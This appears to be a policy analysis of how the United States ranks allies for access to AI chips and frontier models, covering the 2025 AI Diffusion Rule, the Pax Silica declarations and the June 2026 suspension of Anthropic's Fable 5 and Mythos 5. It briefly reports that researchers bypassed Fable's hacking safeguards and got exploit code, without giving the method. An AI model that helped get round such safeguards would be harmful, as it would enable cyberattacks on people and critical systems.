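Each of these partners had something the Americans wanted and could therefore withhold it. Britain had its Caribbean territories, and the Dutch had intelligence on Russia. Ukraine gave Washington confident assessments of what was happening in Moscow, according to Stephen Sestanovich of the Council on Foreign Relations. Withholding is also easy and, as Walsh pointed out, hard to detect.

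The Americans evidently cared about the allies' restrictions, since Ratcliffe travelled to Europe in late October 2025 to reassure allies about sharing, according to Grey Dynamics. The letter from Himes and Castro, which listed the British, Dutch and Colombian restrictions, also gave the administration's opponents in Congress something to use against it.

But the British suspension did not stop the boat strikes, which had killed 83 people by the time Just Security examined their legality. The United States had other ways of finding boats, and Britain never threatened to withhold anything that Washington would have missed badly, such as the output of GCHQ. It could hardly do so without risking its own much larger supply of American intelligence. The suspension did keep Britain out of strikes it thought illegal, which may have been all it wanted.

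The American suspension of March 2025, by contrast, helped to get a concession from Ukraine in under a week. Ukraine was at war and had no substitute for some of what it lost, whereas the United States could do without Caribbean ship tracking. So the power to withhold is mutual but very unequal. It lets a smaller partner refuse to help with a particular policy and makes a complete break damaging for both sides, but gives that partner little say over what the United States does.

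The United States may lose more over time. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) says that American allies are reassessing their vulnerabilities and moving towards greater autonomy in intelligence. If they build more of their own satellites and share more intelligence with each other, Washington will have less to threaten them with and less claim on what they collect. Missile warning will be among the last capabilities they can replace, because the United States has been investing in it since the Cold War.

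## Who counts as trusted: the 2025 chip rule and the Pax Silica declaration

The Five Eyes has had the same five members since the 1950s. For AI, the United States has drawn up two official lists of trusted countries in under two years. In January 2025 the Biden administration put 18 allies in the top group of an export rule for AI chips. In November 2026 the Trump administration and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains. Only Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea are on both lists.

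### How the chip rule sorted the world

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, released its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier controls had mainly kept advanced chips away from China and a few dozen other countries. The new rule required a licence to export these chips anywhere but exempted favoured destinations, so BIS had to put every country into one of three groups.

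The top group consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Buyers there could import unlimited chips if their parent company also had its headquarters in the group. The White House reasoned that these places guarded sensitive technology well and had technology industries aligned with American interests. The bottom group consisted of states under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, which could expect refusal. The middle group contained everyone else, well over a hundred countries, including Switzerland, Poland, India, Israel, Singapore and the Gulf monarchies.

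The middle group faced a cap. BIS measured chips by "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800. Each middle country had an allowance of 790 million for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. India's default allowance was therefore about half the 100,000 H100s that the American developer xAI had installed at a single site in Memphis in 2024.

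Countries and companies could get around the cap in several ways. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s, enough for most universities and hospitals, needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. A government could double its country's allowance by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. Companies could also apply for approved status. One kind of approval let a company from a middle country buy up to about 320,000 advanced chips over two years. Another let big cloud companies from the top group build data centres in most of the world without a separate licence for each. These companies had to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power inside the top group and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle country, and American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

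Approved companies had to protect their networks to a standard that the American government uses for its own sensitive cloud services, guard their buildings, vet their staff, account for their chips in regular reports and limit their dependence on suppliers from embargoed countries. These security conditions had the same purpose as the UKUSA security regulations of 1946, but BIS wrote them alone, whereas Britain had helped to write the 1946 regulations.

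### The control on model weights

The rule also created the first American export control on model weights. It applied to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS exempted open-weight models, since anyone can download them, and any closed model weaker than the best open one. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.

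Developers could send controlled weights without individual licences to companies from top-group countries, as long as the weights went to a location in one of those countries. Sending them elsewhere generally required a licence. This came closer to letting allies hold weights than anything else the US government has put in writing, but no developer had to give Britain or Japan a copy, and none had an obvious commercial reason to. The rule mostly did not restrict hosted access, so a Polish ministry could have gone on using an American chatbot. The main loss for a middle country was computing power, which it would need to train its own large models or to run them at home on a large scale.

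### A divided European Union and an early end

Ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group. The other 17, including Poland, Portugal, Greece, Austria and the Baltic states, were not. This was awkward because the EU is a single market. A German company could send machines to Warsaw without customs checks, but under the rule it might have needed permission from the US government. A Polish company that built its data centre in Germany would still have faced the limits because its headquarters were in Poland.

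Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected on the day of the announcement. They argued that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits and that it was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk. Poland, a NATO member that hosts thousands of American troops, protested too. Third parties in signals intelligence had lived with their lower rank for decades, partly because few people outside the agencies knew about it, whereas BIS published its ranking.

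Nvidia called the rule "misguided", and the American chip industry's trade association complained that the government had rushed it out without consulting companies. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, argued in February that countries in the middle group would begin to doubt American supply and turn to China. All of them stood to lose sales, so their objections were to be expected, but Smith's argument has some force because a rich buyer who has hit a cap will look for another seller. In early 2025, however, China had few advanced chips to spare. Anthropic, by contrast, supported the rule and wanted BIS to tighten the exemption for small orders.

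On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. BIS said the rule burdened companies and damaged diplomacy by downgrading dozens of countries to "second-tier status". It is hard to say how much the allies' anger influenced the decision, because the new administration wanted to sell more chips anyway. President Trump was touring the Gulf that week, and the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates, which the rule had put in the same group as Poland, could now negotiate for themselves.

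### Pax Silica, from seven signatories to ten

The Trump administration's own group of trusted allies began as a coalition on supply chains. In December 2025 the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace"), according to ITIF (2026), an American think tank on technology policy. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, leads the initiative, which covers minerals, energy, chips, factories, data centres and AI. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, lists Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) as guests. It lists the Netherlands as a member, but the Dutch at first took part without signing.

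Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026 and India in February. Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway followed in the spring. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (IANS, 2026) reports that the State Department announced new signatories at a summit in Washington in June, including Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, Argentina, Kazakhstan and Panama. The Commission signed for the EU as a whole (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), so this time Washington did not make the EU accept a split among its member states. By August there were 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. Helberg presented that statement as a break with the restrictive approach, saying governments should not view AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

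Joining was easy, but according to *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026), Washington drafted a letter in August warning the 35 countries that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. Singapore and Kazakhstan reportedly belong to both, and Singapore later signed the November declaration, so by then Washington either had not insisted on the condition or had made an exception.

On 15 November 2026, ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at what the State Department called a Founders Retreat. The signatories were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

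### What the ten promised

The fullest account of the declaration's text is Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on the State Department's press release. The signatories agree that economic security is fundamental to national security and adopt common definitions of what needs protecting in the supply chains for "Super Intelligence", the State Department's term for advanced AI.

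One category, sensitive technologies, covers goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. The other, critical infrastructure, includes ports, power grids, communications networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The ten also call for stronger enforcement of each country's own rules against undue access to either category, and for less dependence on any single supplier.

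They propose five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in important parts of the economy
- cooperation across the supply chain
- secure hubs for industry and shipping
- the security and resilience of AI

A common definition of what to protect is a modest version of the shared classification system that Britain and the United States built in the 1940s, but it lacks the codewords, mutual checks and liaison officers that made that system work. The ten signatories have so far agreed only to set up groups that might discuss such measures. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that the declaration is political and creates no treaty obligations, tariffs or trade bans. Any concrete measure therefore depends on later decisions by each government.

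The funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund, alongside private investors and sovereign wealth funds. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Up to $50 million more is meant for a cargo verification system, starting in Panama. Shippers with trusted status would get their AI hardware through customs faster. The project's official listing gives its total funding as $0, which may be a clerical matter.

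Some members may be asked for a lot in return. The Philippines signed the founding declaration in April 2026 and offered land for an industrial hub. Joshua Bingcang, a Philippine official, said in May that the Americans had asked for the hub to operate under American law and for their personnel to have diplomatic immunity, and that Manila had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity. The Philippines was not one of the ten that signed in San Francisco. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that during the signing, tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting against the hub, which would be about the size of 3,000 football fields.

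### Whether membership brings access to models

Neither declaration grants signatories access to any AI model. The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, comes closest. Its signatories encourage partnership on technologies including "frontier foundation models", and they "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of advances shaping the AI economy. A promise to endeavour is very weak, and the text does not define a trusted partner, set out which level of access a partner would get, or require any notice before access ends.

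The San Francisco declaration adds little. Its ten signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" and hope that diversified supply chains will let countries keep their access to critical ones, but their more detailed commitments are about protection. Model weights would fit the definition of a sensitive technology well, since they are software that a hostile state could use for hacking. A signatory could therefore cite the declaration as a reason to restrict access to weights at least as easily as a reason to share them.

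The founding promise was six months old when the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's two models cut off Britain, Australia, Japan and the other founders as well. India had also signed, and on the day of the June summit S. Krishnan, the senior official in its IT ministry, was seeking an American assurance against "abrupt AI technology cutoffs", according to a headline that ran beside the IANS report. Such an assurance would be worth more to an ally than either declaration, but the ten did not adopt one in November. The G7 talks on trusted partners dealt with access directly, but they were separate and involved a different set of states.

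### Why Canada and New Zealand are missing

Among the Five Eyes members, Canada and New Zealand are missing from the ten signatories named in the State Department's press release, which include Australia and Britain. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists the same ten under the department's photograph.

The State Department most likely invited the coalition's earliest members rather than choosing an inner circle on merit. The ten were the first states to sign the founding declaration, and Sweden, the next to join, was not among them. Canada and New Zealand could not qualify because they had not signed the declaration.

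It is harder to establish why they had not. Canada attended the launch as a guest, so Washington had not shut it out completely, and it has minerals and energy that the coalition needs. By late 2026 Ottawa was putting its effort elsewhere. On 30 October Canada and the EU announced a digital trade agreement and plans for shared digital infrastructure, while both sides' relations with Washington were getting worse (Scott, 2026, *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray*). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, then went to Berlin to promote AI sovereignty (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026, *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships*). A week before the San Francisco meeting, Canada joined France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain in a declaration on AI safety (Nichols, 2026, *Government of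 Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, describes a policy of building capacity at home and joining coalitions issue by issue (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026, *Canada's AI Playbook*).

All this fits a government that wants to depend less on the United States. But it happened almost a year after the launch, so it better explains why Canada stayed out than why it did not sign at the start. Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed both the safety declaration and the founding text of Pax Silica, so signing one does not rule out signing the other.

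New Zealand is not even listed as a guest. The organisers may not have thought of inviting it, since it has no chip industry and far less capital and energy than the Gulf states. Being trusted with American intercepts is evidently not enough to earn a country a place in a coalition about factories and minerals.

### China's objection

The San Francisco text does not mention China, but its references to economic coercion and non-market practices are almost certainly aimed at it. China's Foreign Ministry responded that AI is a common asset of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form exclusive blocs around it. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports this response and adds that cutting China out would raise costs, slow development and deprive other countries' companies of a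 large market. A shorter piece in the newspaper the next day, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, calls the ten an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain.

The economic point is reasonable, since duplicating Chinese refineries and factories will cost a lot. The charge of a blockade is much weaker. The same newspaper quotes the Elcano Royal Institute as observing that the original initiative had no implementation mechanism, and a declaration without one could hardly enforce a blockade. China is also promoting its own framework, so it is not a neutral defender of openness. The August draft letter is better evidence for the Chinese complaint than the San Francisco text, because a rule against joining both sides' frameworks would make the American group exclusive.

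The newspaper also cites a CSIS finding that many middle powers are declining to choose a side and "joining everything". If that is right, the American-led group will include states that also work closely with Beijing. Washington could tolerate this in a coalition that dealt with cargo and minerals, but it would be a serious problem in one that shared model weights.

### Four lists compared

The table groups together states that appear on the same lists.

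| State | Five Eyes | G7 | Chip rule's top group (2025) | San Francisco Declaration (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes (as the exporter) | Yes |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australia | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Zealand | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Japan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France, Germany, Italy | No | Yes | Yes | No |
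| South Korea | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | No | No | Yes | No |
| India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | No | No | No | Yes |

Britain is the only American ally on all four lists. No EU member signed in San Francisco, although ten had been in the chip rule's top group.

States belong to the Five Eyes because they have shared secrets since the Second World War, and no other country has gained membership through its wealth or industry. The G7 is a group of large, rich democracies formed long before the current interest in AI. That makes it a convenient place to discuss access, but membership is a poor test of whether a country would keep a model safe.

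The chip rule's top group contains every member of the Fourteen Eyes intelligence-sharing group, plus Finland, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. There is no evidence that BIS worked from the Fourteen Eyes list, and the overlap may only mean that the same wealthy Western states tend to have strict export controls and good counterintelligence. An alliance with the United States was neither necessary nor sufficient for inclusion. Neutral Ireland got in, presumably helped by the many American technology companies with data centres there, while Poland and the Baltic states did not. Industrial assets also counted. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print them.

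Among the San Francisco ten, assets count for more and a record of keeping secrets for less. Japan and South Korea bring chips and the materials for them, Australia brings minerals, Israel brings chip design, and India brings engineers and a huge market. Qatar and the Emirates bring capital and cheap energy. But assets cannot be the only test, because Taiwan and the Netherlands have them and are not among the ten. Taiwan is probably absent because the signatories do not recognise it as a state. The Dutch signed late, after a domestic debate about whether joining would bring more limits on ASML's sales to China. So a state also had to be willing to align with Washington publicly and early.

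This makes the San Francisco list a poor guide to who might receive the most capable models. American officials had long worried that chips sent to the Gulf would end up helping China, which was one reason they put the Emirates in the middle group. An investment fund does not reduce that worry, which would matter more for model weights than for chips because a thief can copy weights without physically removing anything.

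The lists of trusted AI partners also change much faster than the list of intelligence partners. India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates moved from the middle group of one American scheme to the top group of another in 22 months, while Canada went from the top group of the first to no place in the second. These changes mostly took only a new American president, whereas Australia needed years of vetting and a new security service to regain trust after 1948. An ally that plans its AI policy around its current rank has to allow for the next president changing it.

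## The Mythos models in 2026: allied access granted, blocked and restored

In 2026 American allies got access to Anthropic's Mythos, lost it overnight, and regained it at different times. Mythos was one of the most capable AI models in the world, and Anthropic rates it above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic chose the first users itself, and in June the US Commerce Department intervened. None of the official lists of trusted countries determined who could use the model.

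### The companies pick their users

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April but withheld it from the public because hackers might misuse it. It offered the model to about 40 organisations, at least two of them in the US federal government, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. Anthropic later put the number at roughly 50. Under Project Glasswing, these organisations searched their own code for security flaws and had found more than 10,000 serious ones by early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The head start was valuable because Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

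OpenAI followed with GPT-5.4-Cyber the same month. It released one version widely with strong safeguards and kept a more permissive one for defenders vetted through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. A week later, it showed the model to about 50 federal cyber defence staff in Washington. It also began briefing the other Five Eyes governments so they could go through the vetting and sign up.

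Five Eyes membership made some difference, since OpenAI approached the members as a group at almost the same time as American agencies. But OpenAI was inviting them to apply, and Axios reported that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers. A signals agency that receives American intercepts by right would therefore have been vetted like a commercial customer for access to an American model.

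RUSI traces AI companies' use of tiered access to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it early with selected partners. RUSI sees reasonable arguments for such tiers, including control over where people use a model, but objects that nobody has published the criteria or given those denied access a way to appeal.

In late April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give more organisations access to Mythos, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Relations were bad at the time, and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The NSA was testing Mythos anyway, and Anthropic engineers reportedly help it use the model in operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos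 sends mixed signals* (2026).

### From 40 organisations to more than 15 countries

Anthropic went ahead with the expansion on 2 June, after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the software industry and the US government. About 150 new organisations could join once they met Anthropic's security requirements. It is hard to tell how much the government influenced the choice of organisations.

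Anthropic did not name them. According to Capital Brief, the Financial Times reported that they came from the other four Five Eyes countries and from France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. NATO was also on the list, and Free Press Journal adds the settlement company Euroclear and Swift, the network banks use to send each other payment messages.

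Anthropic selected organisations by how much damage an attack on their software could do. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. By that measure, a Belgian payments network has a stronger claim to access than a New Zealand ministry, regardless of what intelligence their governments share. Organisations in India and Switzerland, which the chip rule had put in its middle group, got access at the same time as those in Britain and Australia.

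The European Union had a harder time getting access and negotiated for weeks. It wanted Mythos partly to study what the model meant for Europe's security. Over the last weekend of May, Anthropic told the European Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

The EU's AI Act also allows the Commission's AI Office to require access to general-purpose models in order to evaluate them, though RUSI observes that developers are reluctant to give a regulator access. This power would not obviously let ENISA use Mythos to find vulnerabilities in European networks. ENISA needed the company's invitation to do that, and the invitation became useless within two weeks.

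### The executive order of 2 June

On the day of the Glasswing expansion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the NSA and other agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA director would decide which models scored high enough to count as "covered frontier models".

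The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose those partners. According to Chatham House, the period was reportedly 90 days in an earlier draft, and lobbying reduced it to 30.

RUSI calls this a "preview before the preview". Under Glasswing, an Australian water company and an American one could have received a new model on the same day. The order would give the American government access first, and both companies would then need to be on a list that the government had helped to write.

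The order does not mention allies. It lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of beneficiaries. The NSA is at the centre of the Five Eyes, but the officials it must consult about the threshold are all American. It could still ask GCHQ informally, because the two agencies have settled technical matters between themselves since the 1950s.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used other laws to impose a licence requirement on two new models.

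### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the researchers' report.

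At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order was a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes it only to "the US government", and some news reports attributed it to Trump instead. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026).

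Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department inform a particular company that it needs a licence when its product might otherwise reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Export lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter, and the department can send one confidentially and without warning.

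Both grounds were weak. American export law covers sending technology abroad and releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States, but users of a hosted model never receive the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

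According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the government will probably reply that access leaks the technology even though the weights stay put. Through distillation, a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. The essay argues that this reply would probably not persuade a court, because the regulations do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export of its source code, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the code from the program.

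Legion, an American legal software company, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access, according to SC Media UK. The government lifted the controls a week later. The legal question matters to allies because most of what they have been offered is hosted access. If the letter was lawful, Washington can end that access for any model at any time without a new rule.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). So the State Department and the intelligence agencies, which know the value of allied cooperation, had no formal opportunity to object.

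### Why both models went dark for everyone

Because the order applied immediately and Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in time, the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. It had almost no alternative for Fable, which it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The small group with access to Mythos 5 would have been easier to sort by nationality, but large American companies employ many foreigners. So does Anthropic, and the order also covered its foreign staff.

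Anthropic argued that the flaw behind the episode was minor. In its tests, several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the order denied British banks a capability that anyone could get from a Chinese developer. Anthropic had a strong interest in playing the problem down, but it also reported that the Commerce Department's own AI testers agreed that its old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

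The administration disagreed, holding that Amazon had raised a real concern and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also talked about hardening the government's national security apparatus, which could happen within a few weeks. That suggests a worry about what such models could do to American systems, beyond the one technique Amazon had found.

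### No exemption for the Five Eyes

The letter required a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, and made no exception for allies. Mayer Brown describes such a requirement as unprecedented. The regulations count as foreign anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The requirement therefore did not apply to a New Zealander with a green card, but it did apply to New Zealand's signals agency, which for this purpose had the same legal standing as Russian military intelligence. *Shifting the Narrative*, by defensebrief, makes the same point about the other three partners.

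Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain had an unusually good case, since its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

Practical difficulties do not explain the refusal. Anthropic could not have identified every Briton among Fable's users, but the department could have named a few British institutions and let Anthropic switch their accounts back on. The department did this for more than 100 American organisations two weeks later.

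The order was also stricter towards close allies than the chip rule the same administration had scrapped in 2025. That rule had favoured 18 of them and put few restrictions on hosted access, whereas the June letter restricted hosted access for all close allies.

The letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some early users therefore kept the older Mythos Preview, including the industrial security company Dragos. It is not clear whether any of the organisations outside the United States also kept access.

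Australia in 1948 and New Zealand in 1985 knew which of their policies the US objected to. In June 2026, the allies had done nothing wrong and there was nothing they could change to regain access, because the dispute was between the US government and an American company, and only those two could settle it.

### Allied reactions and the G7 talks

According to an Al Jazeera report carried by Grenada Chronicle, President Emmanuel Macron called the order a "wake-up call" about the dangers of AI, but thought the limits were bad and the American reaction "strictly nationalist" in some respects. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said the order showed how relying too much on certain models leaves countries vulnerable. Earlier in the year, he had argued that middle powers should pool their computing resources and use their companies' place in the supply chain to bargain, according to a Bloomberg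 story carried by The Edge Singapore. A European Commission spokesman said the EU was assessing the practical side of the ban, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

Politicians out of office were blunter. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said others can unplug infrastructure they control, according to Fortune (2026). The far-left politician Jean-Luc Mélenchon said France must not become a "digital colony" of the United States.

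Many of the critics talked mostly about their own countries' dependence. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* noted that many did not blame America directly. Governments that still hoped to get Mythos back also had good reason to be polite. After the Snowden leaks in 2013, Germany had demanded that Washington promise to behave better. In 2026 the public complaints more often led to calls for European or national models, and a group of British companies had just announced such a model.

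G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner on Monday 15 June, several delegations raised the idea of access for "trusted partners", mainly with Lutnick, who had signed the letter. A White House official said only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies", The Jerusalem Post reported.

The chief executives of the leading AI companies joined the leaders later in the week. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the order at that meeting and reached no firm result. News did emerge that the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to rate the severity of flaws in AI models. RUSI describes the European leaders as trying to join a conversation between the White House and the company. After the summit, Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, which probably helped the allies' access more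 than anything their own leaders had said.

### The joint warning of 22 June

While both models were still off, the cyber security agencies of all five countries issued a joint statement on frontier AI. The agencies included the Australian Signals Directorate, Canada's Communications Security Establishment and New Zealand's GCSB, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued statement on cyber risks* (2026). They expected AI to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

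They urged defenders to use AI themselves, for example to find weaknesses sooner and respond to attacks faster. But an Australian hospital could not use the best tool available for this, because the American government had just forbidden Anthropic to supply it. The hospital was still cut off four days later, when American organisations regained access.

The contradiction was only partial. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) reports that most of the three-page statement restates ordinary advice, such as patching software quickly and keeping systems offline unless they need to be online. Following that advice doesn't require Mythos, and weaker models can also find many flaws. But the episode showed a split within the American government. Its security agencies still treated the other four countries as an inner circle and drafted a common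 warning with them as usual, while its Commerce Department treated them as foreigners.

Cooperation between specialists seems to have held up well. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that although leading figures in the field called the restrictions an own goal that weakened collective defence, trust between European and American cyber communities remained strong after years of joint operations. New Zealand's signals agency likewise kept working with its partners in the 1980s while politicians quarrelled. But signals agencies own what they exchange, whereas American cyber officials did not own Mythos and so could not pass it to colleagues in Canberra.

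### Americans first

On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations named in an annex. The annex listed more than 100 companies and institutions, including many of the largest American corporations, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes them as US-based companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

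The exemption also covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. An Australian working for an exempt American bank could therefore use Mythos 5, but an Australian bank could not. Lutnick evidently accepted foreign users as long as an organisation he had approved was responsible for them. In the Five Eyes, by contrast, a second-party agency receives intelligence in its own right and vouches for its own staff.

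On the same day, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full launch of its new GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. It would first release them to "a small group of trusted partners", whose identities it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step. The arrangement involved no letter or licence, so allied access to OpenAI's newest models now also depended on an informal understanding with Washington.

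The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. It also promised the US government early access to its strongest new models, quick reports on serious misuse, and computing power for joint research. It made these promises only to the US government, although it hoped the arrangement could become a template for global coordination.

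Allied users of Mythos had to wait longer. On 30 June only the American organisations approved four days earlier had access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over the other Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign. The legal barrier had gone, but Anthropic had seen over the previous two and a half weeks what could happen if it displeased the government. It was unlikely to give its most sensitive model to foreigners before checking that the government did not object. An informal veto of this kind is harder for an ally to contest than a licence requirement, because there is no rule to challenge in court.

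### The Sydney communiqué

The interior and security ministers of the five countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. Tony Burke, the Australian host, said that AI's growing capacity to cause harm had dominated the talks (Deccan Chronicle, *Five Eyes Nations Discuss AI To Combat Terrorism, Organised Crime*). In their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), the ministers committed to work more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models". This is the closest the Five Eyes has come to a joint position on sharing AI.

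The commitment is weak. The ministers do not say who should get access, to which models, or how soon "timely" is. They do not promise that the United States will not cut off the others' access, or even that it will warn them first. The sentence is about collaboration with industry, so it leaves companies to supply the access.

The ministers' wording is close to that of the June executive order. The order provides for trusted partners to have early access "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". The ministers want timely access "to support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security". Whoever drafted the ministers' sentence probably had the order at hand. If so, the other four governments may have been trying to get themselves included in the American scheme, and "timely" may have been as much as Washington would accept in place of "early".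 This is a guess from the wording, and the phrases are common enough in this field that the match could be a coincidence.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, whose department helps design the voluntary scheme under the order, signed for the United States. But the Commerce Department, which does not normally take part in these meetings, imposed the June controls, so a promise by Mullin's department would not have stopped Lutnick's letter.

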